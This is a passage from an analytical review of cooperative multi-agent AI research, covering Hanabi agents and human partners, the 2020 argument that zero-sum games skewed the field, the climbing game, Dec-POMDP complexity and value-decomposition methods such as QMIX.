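$$\sum_{g} P(g \mid h, \pi_0)\,V(g, \pi_1).$$

The sum runs over every full history $g$ that fits what the player has seen, including the hidden cards. $P(g \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that history if past moves came from $\pi_0$, and $V(g, \pi_1)$ is the expected score from there if future moves come from $\pi_1$. Alice removes the barrier because she can expect Bob to act sensibly on what he sees, but can't expect him to know what a light means.

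The result is level 1. Repeating the procedure with level 1 as the new $\pi_0$ gives level 2, which treats a hint as coming from a player who shares useful facts. Conventions therefore return one step at a time. Hu and colleagues prove that each step has a single solution for a given starting policy, so separate training runs should arrive at the same conventions. The next table includes scores with Clone Bot, a program that imitates how people played on an online site.

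| Method | With training partner | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 players can reach nearly 21 points using literal information alone, so conventions add only about three more points in the two-player game. SAD's agents gained those points but scored almost nothing with partners they hadn't trained with.

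Off-belief learning relies on players taking turns. When two drivers choose a side of the road at the same time, there are no past moves to reinterpret, and the method can settle on either side, as self-play can. Hu and colleagues also note that people adapt to a new partner and establish conventions during a game, but their agents don't.

### Human partners

Clone Bot is only a stand-in for people, but the Other-Play study tested agents with human partners. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but never with the same person on the same deck. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and the self-play agent 9.15, counting the cards played before a team lost its last life. Teams lost all their lives in 45 per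 cent of games with Other-Play and 85 per cent with self-play. Other-Play did better on 15 of the decks and worse on three.

Unlike the agents that had averaged 2.52 in cross-play, the self-play agent in this test scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random starting point. It still did badly with people, so good cross-play within one method was a poor guide to how well this agent would play with humans.

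*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average Hanabi score of 17 for pairs of people on one online site and 15 for people paired with the best rule-based program. People who share detailed conventions score much higher. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, released 1,858 two-player games by such players. The average score was 23.37, but no game scored below 13, so the collection probably leaves out failures.

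*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people played with a range of programs. The team's score only weakly predicted which partners people preferred. How varied a program's actions were, how well it played with other programs, and how often it made moves that looked irrational were better predictors. In tests between programs, scores depended heavily on the choice of partners. The level 4 off-belief agent averaged 23.9 with separately trained agents of its own kind but 13.5 across a pool of other programs, where an Other-Play agent averaged 16.4. The pool included several close relatives of the Other-Play agent, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

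Dizdarević and colleagues tried to make such tests cheaper by training artificial players on more than 147,000 human games. They first trained the players to imitate people, then let them improve through self-play with a penalty for straying from human choices. Researchers can submit an agent for 1,000 games with these players, which stay on a private server so that nobody can train against them. The human games all follow one community's conventions, so the test measures how well an agent fits in with that community.

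### Language models

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, January 2026) reported how 17 language models played Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, while the others stayed below 10. The top models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so these results do not show how well current models play.

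The scores depended on how much information the prompt included about what each player knew. When models had to keep their own notes instead of receiving a list of the possibilities for every card, o3 lost about 1.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7. Scores could differ even more between evaluations. An earlier benchmark gave DeepSeek-R1 a 6 in the two-player game, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt.

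The most interesting result from Ramesh and colleagues is that teams mixing two language models, Grok-3-mini and o4-mini, avoided the collapse seen in SAD's agents. Teams made up only of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two. Language models learn from human writing, which may give them compatible ideas about what a hint means. They may also have few conventions that could conflict, since they score well below the 21 points that off-belief learning reached with literal information alone. Ramesh and colleagues tested only this one pair of models in mixed teams and describe the evidence as preliminary.

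They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on games played by o3, with another language model rating the possible moves. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points. Its success rate also rose from 61 to 73 per cent on a different cooperative task, in which ten agents each propose a number and the total has to match a hidden target. When they repeated that test, the rate rose from 60.5 to 71.5 per cent.

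### Why these games became prominent late

Hanabi came out in 2010, too late to be a test problem in the era of Deep Blue. The earliest research on it that Bard and colleagues found dates from 2015, so the delay before their challenge was short. Bridge is a better test of whether AI researchers neglected partnership. They had worked on it for decades, which counts against any claim that they ignored communication between partners. However, programs such as GIB used conventions developed by people, which avoided the question of how partners come to share them.

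The lack of an opponent probably made Hanabi less attractive. A Hanabi program cannot defeat a world champion in front of an audience, and self-play scores soon neared the maximum. Dizdarević and colleagues cite a 2019 program that averaged 24.61 out of 25. But bridge has opponents, tournaments and champions, and it still produced no counterpart to Deep Blue's victory. Yeh and Lin blamed the bidding, where partners must make decisions together with incomplete information. Their explanation fits the NukkAI match, which left out bidding.

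Testing with people is also slow and expensive. Bard and colleagues mention the difficulty of recruiting players, fatigue, and online players' habit of abandoning a game once a perfect score is out of reach. People also pick up information from a partner's eye movements and hesitation. For *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played four games with artificial partners, 376 in all. By comparison, Hu and colleagues ran 10,000 games for every pair of agents in their cross-play table.

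Researchers rarely paired their programs with one another, although doing so takes only computer time. Most early work on Hanabi reported only self-play results. That practice does less harm in chess or two-player poker, but in Hanabi it hid the most important failure, which was that programs could play badly with unfamiliar partners. Researchers soon began to test for this. A 2018 competition had a track for mixed teams, and a year later Bard and colleagues made play with unfamiliar partners half of their challenge.

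## The 2020 argument that zero-sum games skewed research

Hanabi added a cooperative game to a list of test problems that were mostly contests. In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues called for a whole field of research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. They based this partly on the argument that machine learning had concentrated too heavily on pure conflict. Other researchers had already made parts of the case.

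### Kraus, Rahwan and Crandall

Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, sorted problems for artificial agents by five features: how far the agents share a goal, whether their designers can agree on rules, how many agents there are, whether people take part, and how many resources communication and computation use. For example, two programs that work for the same online shop share a goal. Programs for different shops are each designed to get the best deal for their owner, but both may gain from a trade.

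One of Kraus's own projects concerned computers that store information for clients in different regions. When new data arrive, each computer negotiates to have them stored where its own profit would be highest. The computers take turns proposing where all the new data should go. If all the others accept a proposal, it takes effect, and if any computer opts out, the negotiation ends. Otherwise the next computer makes a counter-offer. Delay is bad for all of them because none can use the new data until they agree. Kraus found simple, stable strategies that led to efficient agreements without delay and gave better results than the fixed allocation rule then in use.

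Kraus mainly argued that AI researchers should borrow from game theory, physics, operations research and philosophy, and she did not complain about zero-sum games. She also divided distributed AI into two basic branches, research on agents with a shared goal and research on self-interested agents. Some AI researchers were therefore already working on mixed motives in 1997.

Iyad Rahwan made a more direct criticism when he told MIT Technology Review about a "blind spot". He respected the milestones in games but thought that the focus on beating people had led researchers to neglect other ways of measuring and advancing AI. He was discussing *Cooperating with Machines*, a study that Crandall, Oudah and colleagues released as a preprint in 2017 and published in 2018. They wrote that most AI milestones had involved either competing with people or helping teammates with a common goal, although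 many real encounters are neither.

Crandall and colleagues first had 25 existing algorithms play one another in repeated two-player games with two actions per player. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst result and survival in a simulated evolution, for games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, which gave each algorithm 18 ranks. The table shows the average of these ranks for some of the algorithms.

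| Algorithm | Average rank out of 25 |
|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 |
| Fictitious play | 8.1 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | 15.3 |
| Exp3 (minimises regret) | 17.2 |
| GIGA-WoLF (minimises regret) | 18.1 |
| WMA (minimises regret) | 19.2 |
| Random play | 24.4 |

Crandall and colleagues pointed out that regret minimisation is the central component of the champion poker programs. Its low ranks suggest that a method can excel at two-player poker and do badly where players could cooperate. But methods associated with conflict did not always rank below cooperative ones. Fictitious play, which Julia Robinson had proved converges in zero-sum games, came sixth. Tit-for-tat, a classic cooperative strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. It finished only slightly above the regret minimisers because it was not consistently effective in the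 other games.

The winner, S++, has a set of ready-made strategies, such as bullying the partner or proposing a fair pattern of play. It sets a target payoff per round and chooses a strategy that could reach it. After using that strategy for several rounds, it adjusts the target based on what it earned. When S++ played with people, they reached the mutually cooperative solution in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People did not consistently cooperate with one another either.

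Crandall and colleagues then added messages. The new program, S#, announces its current plan and favors strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. In the final experiment, with 66 people, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the program. Such messages are useless in a two-player zero-sum game, so a researcher working only on those games would have no reason to build a program that sends them.

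### The premises of the argument

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had eight authors, seven of whom worked at DeepMind, which had built AlphaGo and AlphaStar. Its criticism of the emphasis on zero-sum games was therefore partly self-criticism. The argument has four premises.

1. The most famous results in multi-agent research come from games of pure conflict, from backgammon to StarCraft.
2. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning cite research on pure conflict more than papers in neighbouring fields do.
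3. Pure conflict is rare, both among possible games and in life.
4. Two-player zero-sum games give agents no opportunity to learn to cooperate.

They concluded that games with some common interest would be a particularly fruitful subject for future research. Dafoe and five co-authors, including Eric Horvitz and Gillian Hadfield, made the case to a wider audience in a 2021 commentary in *Nature*. They added that other AI research probably won't produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The argument depends on this claim, because the choice of games would matter much less if agents became cooperative simply by becoming more capable.

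### Famous results and citations

A match against a world champion attracts press coverage whatever its scientific value, so a list of famous results may reflect what journalists cover more than what researchers study. The list also leaves out Capture the Flag and Dota 2, which Dafoe and colleagues put in a footnote because players on the same team share a common interest. They therefore looked for more systematic evidence in citations.

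The 2020 paper used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to label multi-agent papers as being about common interest, mixed motives or conflicting interests. It then calculated how papers in different fields divided their citations among these categories. Work on conflicting interests received around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers.

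The difference between fields is large, but 85 to 90 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning still went to papers without the conflict label. The figures therefore support the claim that machine learning focused more on conflict than neighbouring fields did, but not that conflict took up most of its attention. Economics is also a doubtful standard of comparison, since much of it concerns trade, from which both sides usually gain. The other multi-agent papers are a better standard, and they show a smaller gap, a factor of two and a half to four.

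Dafoe and colleagues call their keyword labels a rough proxy, and their description of the method gives no estimate of how often the labels were wrong. A paper that mentions chess may be about something else. Labeling errors could create a false gap between fields if they were more common in some fields than in others. "Chess" names a standard AI test problem, while an economist writing about conflict may use words such as "war" or "strike", so the labels could easily miss more of the conflict papers cited by economists than of those cited by AI researchers.

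A citation also takes much less effort than a research project. Suppose a hundred papers about cooperation each cite ten multi-agent papers, and one of the ten is always the AlphaGo paper, cited in the introduction as an example of progress. Work on conflict then receives 10 per cent of the citations, although none of the hundred papers studies conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* itself cites the papers on chess, Go, poker and StarCraft that it criticizes. One could reply that a field has some kind of bias if everyone writing in it feels obliged to mention AlphaGo. That bias would be in what researchers find impressive, and it might have little effect on what they work on.

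### How rare is pure conflict?

The evidence that pure conflict is rare among possible games comes from counting the simplest ones, in which two players each have two actions. If each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst without ties, there are 24 possible rankings for each player and $24 \times 24 = 576$ payoff tables. Swapping the two rows or the two columns only relabels the actions, so every game appears four times, leaving 144 distinct games. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest.

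In a game of pure conflict, one player's ranking of the outcomes is the reverse of the other's. Only one of the second player's 24 possible rankings is that reverse, so at most $144/24 = 6$ of the games are pure conflict, about 4 per cent. Even these six may contain a common interest once the sizes of the payoffs matter, as when Ann and Bob ranked three outcomes in opposite order but both preferred a coin toss to the middle one. Exact opposition is much rarer in larger games. If each player has three actions, there are nine outcomes, and only one of the 362,880 possible rankings is the reverse of a given ranking.

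The two players' rankings are identical in only six of the 144 games, so pure common interest is as rare in this count as pure conflict. The remaining 132 games are mixed-motive. If rarity is a reason to study chess less, it is also a reason to study Hanabi, a cooperative game, less. The count supports more research on mixed-motive games, but not replacing contests with purely cooperative games.

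A count of types also doesn't measure how often people encounter each one. The catalogue lists every game once, whether it describes rush-hour traffic or a situation that never occurs. It doesn't measure the size of the players' common interest either. Two rivals count as having mixed motives if their rankings are one swap away from exact opposition, even if the payoffs they disagree about are a thousand times larger than those they agree about.

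Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is also relatively rare in the real world, and they give examples of common interests that are hard to realise. A driver might let another car cut in if the other driver could promise to move on to the next lane. Governments would all gain from agreeing to report disease outbreaks honestly and share supplies, but each may be tempted to break the agreement in a crisis. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* later made the stronger claim that virtually all interactions between people could be described as mixed-motive.

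These are examples, not a survey, but the claim is easy to accept because pure conflict requires that the parties have no interests in common. Even two sides in a lawsuit usually both want to limit their legal costs. It is much harder to say how often the common interest is large enough to change what a well-designed agent should do, and neither the count nor the examples show that.

### Can agents learn cooperation elsewhere?

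The premise that two-player zero-sum games offer no chance to cooperate is true by definition, but it doesn't show that researchers were wrong to study them. Tractable cases are a sound place to start, and Dafoe and colleagues agree that these games were productive for early multi-agent research. They also acknowledge that work on conflict can help with cooperation. For example, researchers improved results in mixed-motive games by using counterfactual regret minimisation, which came from work on poker.

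The 2020 argument is that researchers focused too much on zero-sum games. That focus lasted longer in demonstrations than in theory. Littman restricted himself to zero-sum games in 1994, and Hu and Wellman had proposed an extension to general-sum games by 1998. The programs that made headlines played competitive games for much longer, up to Pluribus and AlphaStar in 2019.

The further claim in *Nature*, that cooperative intelligence won't emerge as a by-product, is harder to check because it is about the future. GovAI's *Cooperative AI*, which carries the commentary's summary, gives the example of self-driving vehicles that were mastering the natural world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. This shows that the two abilities can develop at different speeds, but not that coordination needs its own research programme.

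Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that ability alone may not be enough, because capable agents can have different ideas of fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 10 units between them, Bob can use at most 5, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the division with the largest product of gains, which is 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get. That maximum is 10 for Ann and 5 for Bob, so each gets two-thirds of it, about 6.67 for Ann and 3.33 for Bob. If Ann insists on the second rule and Bob on the first, their demands add up to 11.67 and they get nothing, even though neither has miscalculated.

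Language models provide some evidence in the other direction. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people took part in social dilemmas with communication. Language-model agents won people's cooperation about as often as other people did, but only when the researchers gave them a fair persona. Selfish and cooperative personas did less well. Since language models learn mainly from human writing, some skill at cooperation seems to come from training for other purposes, although here it depended on the persona chosen. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cautions that toy experiments with current models are not robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

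### Concessions and the risk of collusion

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged existing work on cooperation. They wrote that multi-agent reinforcement learning seemed to be turning naturally towards Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked and team contests, and that research on alliances and tax policy was growing. They said they wrote from the perspective of people immersed in deep learning and reinforcement learning, and listed decades of work elsewhere in AI on negotiation, auctions and institutions. They attributed slow progress in some of these areas to the complexity of the problems. If so, work on cooperation may have lagged because it was difficult, whether or not researchers were interested in contests.

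Dafoe and colleagues also warned that more cooperation is not always better. If the jailer is counted as a third player in the prisoner's dilemma, the suspects' cooperation comes at the jailer's expense. Similarly, two firms can cooperate at their customers' expense by fixing prices. The researchers cited work suggesting that pricing algorithms may increase the risk of such collusion even without explicit communication. They noted that societies forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam.

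The same skills can also be used for coercion. An agent that can make a believable promise can usually make a believable threat, and understanding other people helps it find their weaknesses. Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesized that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while better coercive skills on all sides tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay about as evenly matched as before.

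This depends on the gains being widely shared. Two firms with excellent bargaining software could still exploit thousands of customers who cannot act together, so a regulator might prefer the software to be good at competing.

### Baumann's explanations

Baumann's thesis suggests several reasons why most headline results in multi-agent settings came from two-player zero-sum games. These games tend to be more exciting, with a clear winner and loser. They are easy to benchmark by checking whether the program beat its opponent. Opponents of increasing skill provide a natural training sequence, and the mathematics is simpler than for games with mixed motives.

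Baumann offers these as possible reasons and doesn't try to measure their influence, but the history supports some of them in particular cases. Public excitement helped sustain computer chess, and researchers chose two-player poker partly because its mathematics was convenient. Neither reason explains much about the choices of researchers whose work never reached the newspapers and who were free to simplify their problem by giving all the agents the same goal.

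Baumann writes that most work on multi-agent reinforcement learning considers fully cooperative settings, and that mixed motives have received less emphasis. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* describes a historical emphasis on both purely competitive and purely cooperative games, and Crandall and colleagues had said much the same about AI milestones. On this account researchers favoured the two simple extremes, so it would be misleading to say they preferred conflict. Baumann also notes that the standard model of reinforcement learning has only one agent, which leaves out both conflict and cooperation.

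The number of people who repeat the 2020 complaint about zero-sum games is weak evidence that it is right, because some of them worked together. Thore Graepel, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, was one of Baumann's two supervisors. The complaint has also become a standard way to introduce the subject. For example, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* contrasts AI's interest in zero-sum games with the cooperation that makes up much of human social life.

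### Prominence, volume, methods and intuitions

The claim that zero-sum games skewed research could mean that they dominated the field's reputation, the amount of work done, its methods or its researchers' intuitions. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

The list of famous results and the citation study both suggest that research on contests was unusually prominent in machine learning. A stricter test would take results of similar technical difficulty, some on contests and some on cooperative problems, and compare their press coverage, prizes and citations. Without that comparison, it remains possible that AlphaGo was famous simply because it was an exceptional piece of work.

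Researchers could test whether contests took up too much of the field's effort by randomly sampling papers from each year and recording what kind of game each one studied. They would also have to count money and computing time, since a project like AlphaStar used far more of both than a typical paper. Citation shares cannot replace such a count. Baumann's description of the field suggests that cooperative work was plentiful, as do the more than 160 studies of people cooperating with machines mentioned in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023).

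A field could produce many papers on cooperation and still rely on methods that suit only zero-sum games. Showing that this happened would require experiments in which those methods fail in other games, and evidence that researchers kept using them when better ones were available or within reach. Crandall and colleagues' comparison offers some evidence on the first point, but its results are mixed.

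The claim about intuitions is the hardest to test because it concerns assumptions that researchers may not state. One such assumption would be that a program that plays well with copies of itself will also play well with others. That is much safer to assume in two-player poker than in Hanabi. The early Hanabi papers that reported only self-play scores may reflect this belief, but the researchers may simply have chosen the easiest test to run.

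Vocabulary is a smaller clue. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (2023) uses "co-player" for other agents outside zero-sum games, while Baumann, in a thesis about cooperation, often calls the other player the opponent. But researchers can keep using a word from chess without it affecting their research. A more convincing test would give the same mixed-motive problem to researchers who had worked mainly on contests and to others who had not, then compare what they built and how they tested it.

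## The cooperative multi-agent learning literature as counter-evidence

The large literature on teams of learning agents is the main evidence against the claim that contests took up most of researchers' effort. It is also as old as the work on contests. In 1993, a year before Littman published minimax-Q, Ming Tan compared agents that learned independently with agents that cooperated. Later researchers trace independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment, to his paper.

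### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, asked whether reinforcement learners find the best outcome when they all receive the same reward. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which observe their partners' actions, estimate a value for every combination of actions, and predict that a partner will behave as it has so far. In a game like choosing a side of the road, both soon learned to coordinate. The joint-action learners did only slightly better despite having more information, because they still chose each action by its average value against the partner's past behaviour.

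The climbing game is harder. Ann and Bob each choose high, middle or low, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | Bob: high | Bob: middle | Bob: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: high | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Ann: middle | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Ann: low | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is plainly 11, but learners who start by acting at random usually miss it.

1. Against a random partner, Ann averages −6.3 with high, −7.7 with middle and 3.7 with low. Bob's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore settle on low and get 5.
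2. While Ann plays low, Bob finds that middle pays 6 and switches to it.
3. While Bob plays middle, Ann finds that middle pays 7 and switches too.
4. Neither then has a reason to move. Whoever tries high alone costs them both 30.

If Bob divides his choices between high and middle, he has to choose high more than 77 per cent of the time before high becomes Ann's best action. His occasional experiments with high won't persuade her to choose it. Joint-action learners can get stuck in the same way, even though their estimates include the payoff of 11.

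Claus and Boutilier stated a theorem, with an informal argument for it, that both kinds of learner eventually reach an equilibrium. But the outcome worth 7 is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the best outcome. In a two-player zero-sum game, it wouldn't matter which equilibrium the learners reached, because all equilibria have the same value. Researchers now call the problem relative overgeneralisation, which *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines as agents settling on a worse equilibrium because its actions give a higher average reward when the partner's action is arbitrary.

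In 2000 Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed an optimistic remedy, in which an independent learner ignores any result that would lower its estimate of an action. In the climbing game, Ann's estimates then rise to 11 for high, 7 for middle and 6 for low, and Bob's rise to 11, 7 and 5, so both choose high. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds the best outcome if rewards and transitions involve no chance and only one combination of actions is best. If two combinations are equally good, each agent may aim for a different one. Claus and Boutilier had already had this problem with their own optimistic learners, and solved it in a small test by also weighing how likely the partner was to match each action.

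Many newer methods still fail to find the best outcome in the climbing game. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine algorithms on 25 rounds of the game. A perfect team would score 275, and a team stuck at the middle outcome would score 175. The algorithms' average scores were between 170 and 195. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that adding optimism to one of these algorithms raised its score from 175 to 275. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a test.

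### Why teams with private information are hard to plan for

In the climbing game, anyone who can see the table can find the best plan by looking for the largest number. The problem becomes much harder when teammates see different things. The standard model for this case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a Markov game in which all agents share one reward and each receives only its own observations, which may not reveal the full state. Each agent needs a policy that maps its observations so far to an action, and the goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

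The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of decisions. Suppose two robots each receive one of two signals before every decision and then choose between two actions. Over three decisions, a robot can face $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ different histories of signals, so it has $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ policies, and the pair has about 268 million. Over ten decisions, each robot has $2^{2046}$ policies.

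Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. Planning for one agent that sees the full state takes polynomial time. With two or more agents that each see only part of the state, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Solving it probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. By contrast, the claim that finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game is hard depends on an unproven assumption about PPAD.

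The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The environment picks two squares on a huge grid and shows each agent only one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule about which tiles may be neighbours. To be certain of avoiding the penalty, the agents must already have agreed on a valid tiling for the entire grid, and finding out whether one exists is extremely hard. The agents never have a conflict of interest, but they have to act consistently without knowing what the other has seen.

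### Who gets the credit

In their 2005 survey, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Panait and Luke cited more than 300 works, though not all of them concerned cooperation. They called the number of papers on cooperative learning large "despite the relative youth of the field". They counted a system as cooperative if the experimenter intended the agents to cooperate, even if the agents did not all receive the same reward.

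That broad definition matters because researchers often split up the team's reward to make learning easier. Panait and Luke describe two robots that collect items and must cross a narrow bridge. If each is rewarded only for its own deliveries, neither has a reason to let the other cross first, and the designer has accidentally turned a team problem into a mixed-motive game. Rewarding both for the total removes the conflict but brings back the credit assignment problem that DeepMind faced in Capture the Flag. The survey also describes experiments by Tucker Balch in which individual rewards worked better for collecting items and shared rewards worked better for soccer.

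For this reason the survey also covers general-sum methods, including Nash-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning. Dafoe and colleagues described it as mostly limited to pure common interest, which is a fair summary, but the literature on teams did include some work on mixed motives.

### Training together and acting apart

Since about 2016, most work on learning in teams has used centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning program has access to the full state and every agent's observations. Afterwards, each agent acts independently, using only what it can observe. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the dominant approach in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning.

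Such a program could learn a value for every combination of actions, but five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations, and an agent acting alone can't choose a combination. Value decomposition avoids both problems by building the team's value out of one value per agent. The simplest version, which Peter Sunehag and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds them up:

$$Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,u_i).$$

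Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the combination of actions and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s part of it. For simplicity, each agent can see the state $s$ in this formula. If every agent picks its own highest-valued action, the sum is as large as possible, so the team has to compare only 50 numbers instead of 100,000.

*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with a more flexible formula, based on the observation that addition isn't needed for this to work. It is enough that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's value:

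$$Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{u}) = f_s\big(Q_1(s,u_1),\dots,Q_n(s,u_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 .$$

A neural network learns the function $f_s$, and the designers enforce the condition by giving the network no negative weights.

The condition rules out games in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammate does. One of the smallest examples is choosing a side of the road. If Ann's own value for left is at least as high as her value for right, QMIX must rate left at least as highly as right whatever Bob does, even when Bob keeps right and left causes a crash. If she values right more, the same problem arises when Bob keeps left. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) gives the closest fits that QMIX can produce. It can estimate the payoff as 1 when both keep left and $\tfrac13$ otherwise, or as 1 when both keep right and $\tfrac13$ otherwise.

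With either fit, the two drivers still choose the same side, because they trained together and share that fit. The error does more harm in games like the next one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −20 | −20 |
| B | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −20 | 0 | 0 |

QMIX is trained to minimize the total squared error of its estimates. The closest estimates that would lead both agents to A are 8 for the best outcome and −10 for the other eight, with a total error of 800. QMIX can reduce the error to 627 by estimating the four zeros correctly and giving the other five outcomes, including the best one, an estimate of −14.4. But both agents then avoid A, and the team gets 0 instead of 8. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues used a similar table with a penalty of 12, although with that penalty the closest fit would lead both agents to A.

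Their remedy is to give more weight to errors on good outcomes. In this example, counting errors on the other eight outcomes half as much is enough to make the agents choose A. They proved that a suitable weighting always exists, but the simplest version requires already knowing the best combination. A more practical version gives extra weight to any outcome that QMIX currently underestimates, which is another form of optimism.

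### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge as a shared test for these methods. It covers only small battles, without resource gathering or army building. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is near it, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. QMIX, the paper's method, beat independent Q-learning and a simple sum of the agents' values, especially in harder scenarios and those with mixed unit types.

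*SMACv2* (2022), a revised version of SMAC, randomises the starting positions and varies the types of unit (Park, Lee and Han, 2025, *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). These changes make it harder for a team to win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

Papoudakis and colleagues included five of the original battles in their comparison of nine algorithms. Another of the nine was multi-agent PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts an agent's policy directly but limits how far each update can move it. In the multi-agent version, a second network called a critic receives the whole state during training and estimates how well the team is doing. The agents don't need the critic after training. The table gives average scores, which are comparable within a row but not between rows.

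| Task | Independent Q-learning | Independent PPO | Multi-agent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | 195 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| StarCraft, large mixed army (MMM2) | 13.7 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| StarCraft, three units against five | 21.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| Warehouse with four robots | 0.7 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.3 |

Multi-agent PPO did well in most tasks and had a clear advantage in the warehouse task, where robots receive a reward only for a complete delivery. But the PPO methods trained on ten times as many steps as the Q-learning methods. Papoudakis and colleagues consider the comparison fair because PPO can't reuse old experience, but the extra steps would matter wherever experience is hard to collect.

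No method did best everywhere, and in one battle the simplest method had the highest average. A critic with full information did not help in the climbing game either. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses that game to show that one kind of centralised critic gives agents the same learning signal, on average, as separate critics would. Learning about combinations can also make performance worse when there are too many to try. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), predators that acted on the best-looking combination did better on a five-by-five grid with fast prey but worse on an eight-by-eight grid, because combinations they had never tried looked best.

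### How much of the field was this?

Researchers have studied teams so much that competitive games probably did not crowd out work on cooperation in general. Some benchmarks consist entirely of fully cooperative tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues used 25 tasks, all of them fully cooperative, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) covers cooperative tasks such as foraging, warehouse deliveries and cooking in Overcooked.

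But a benchmark that includes only cooperative tasks can't show what share of researchers worked on other problems. The citation study by Dafoe and colleagues separates zero-sum, common-interest and mixed-motive games, but it counts citations rather than papers, and Panait and Luke's "large" isn't a proportion. None of these sources counts the papers in each class, so although the volume of cooperative research is well established, its size relative to work on contests isn't.

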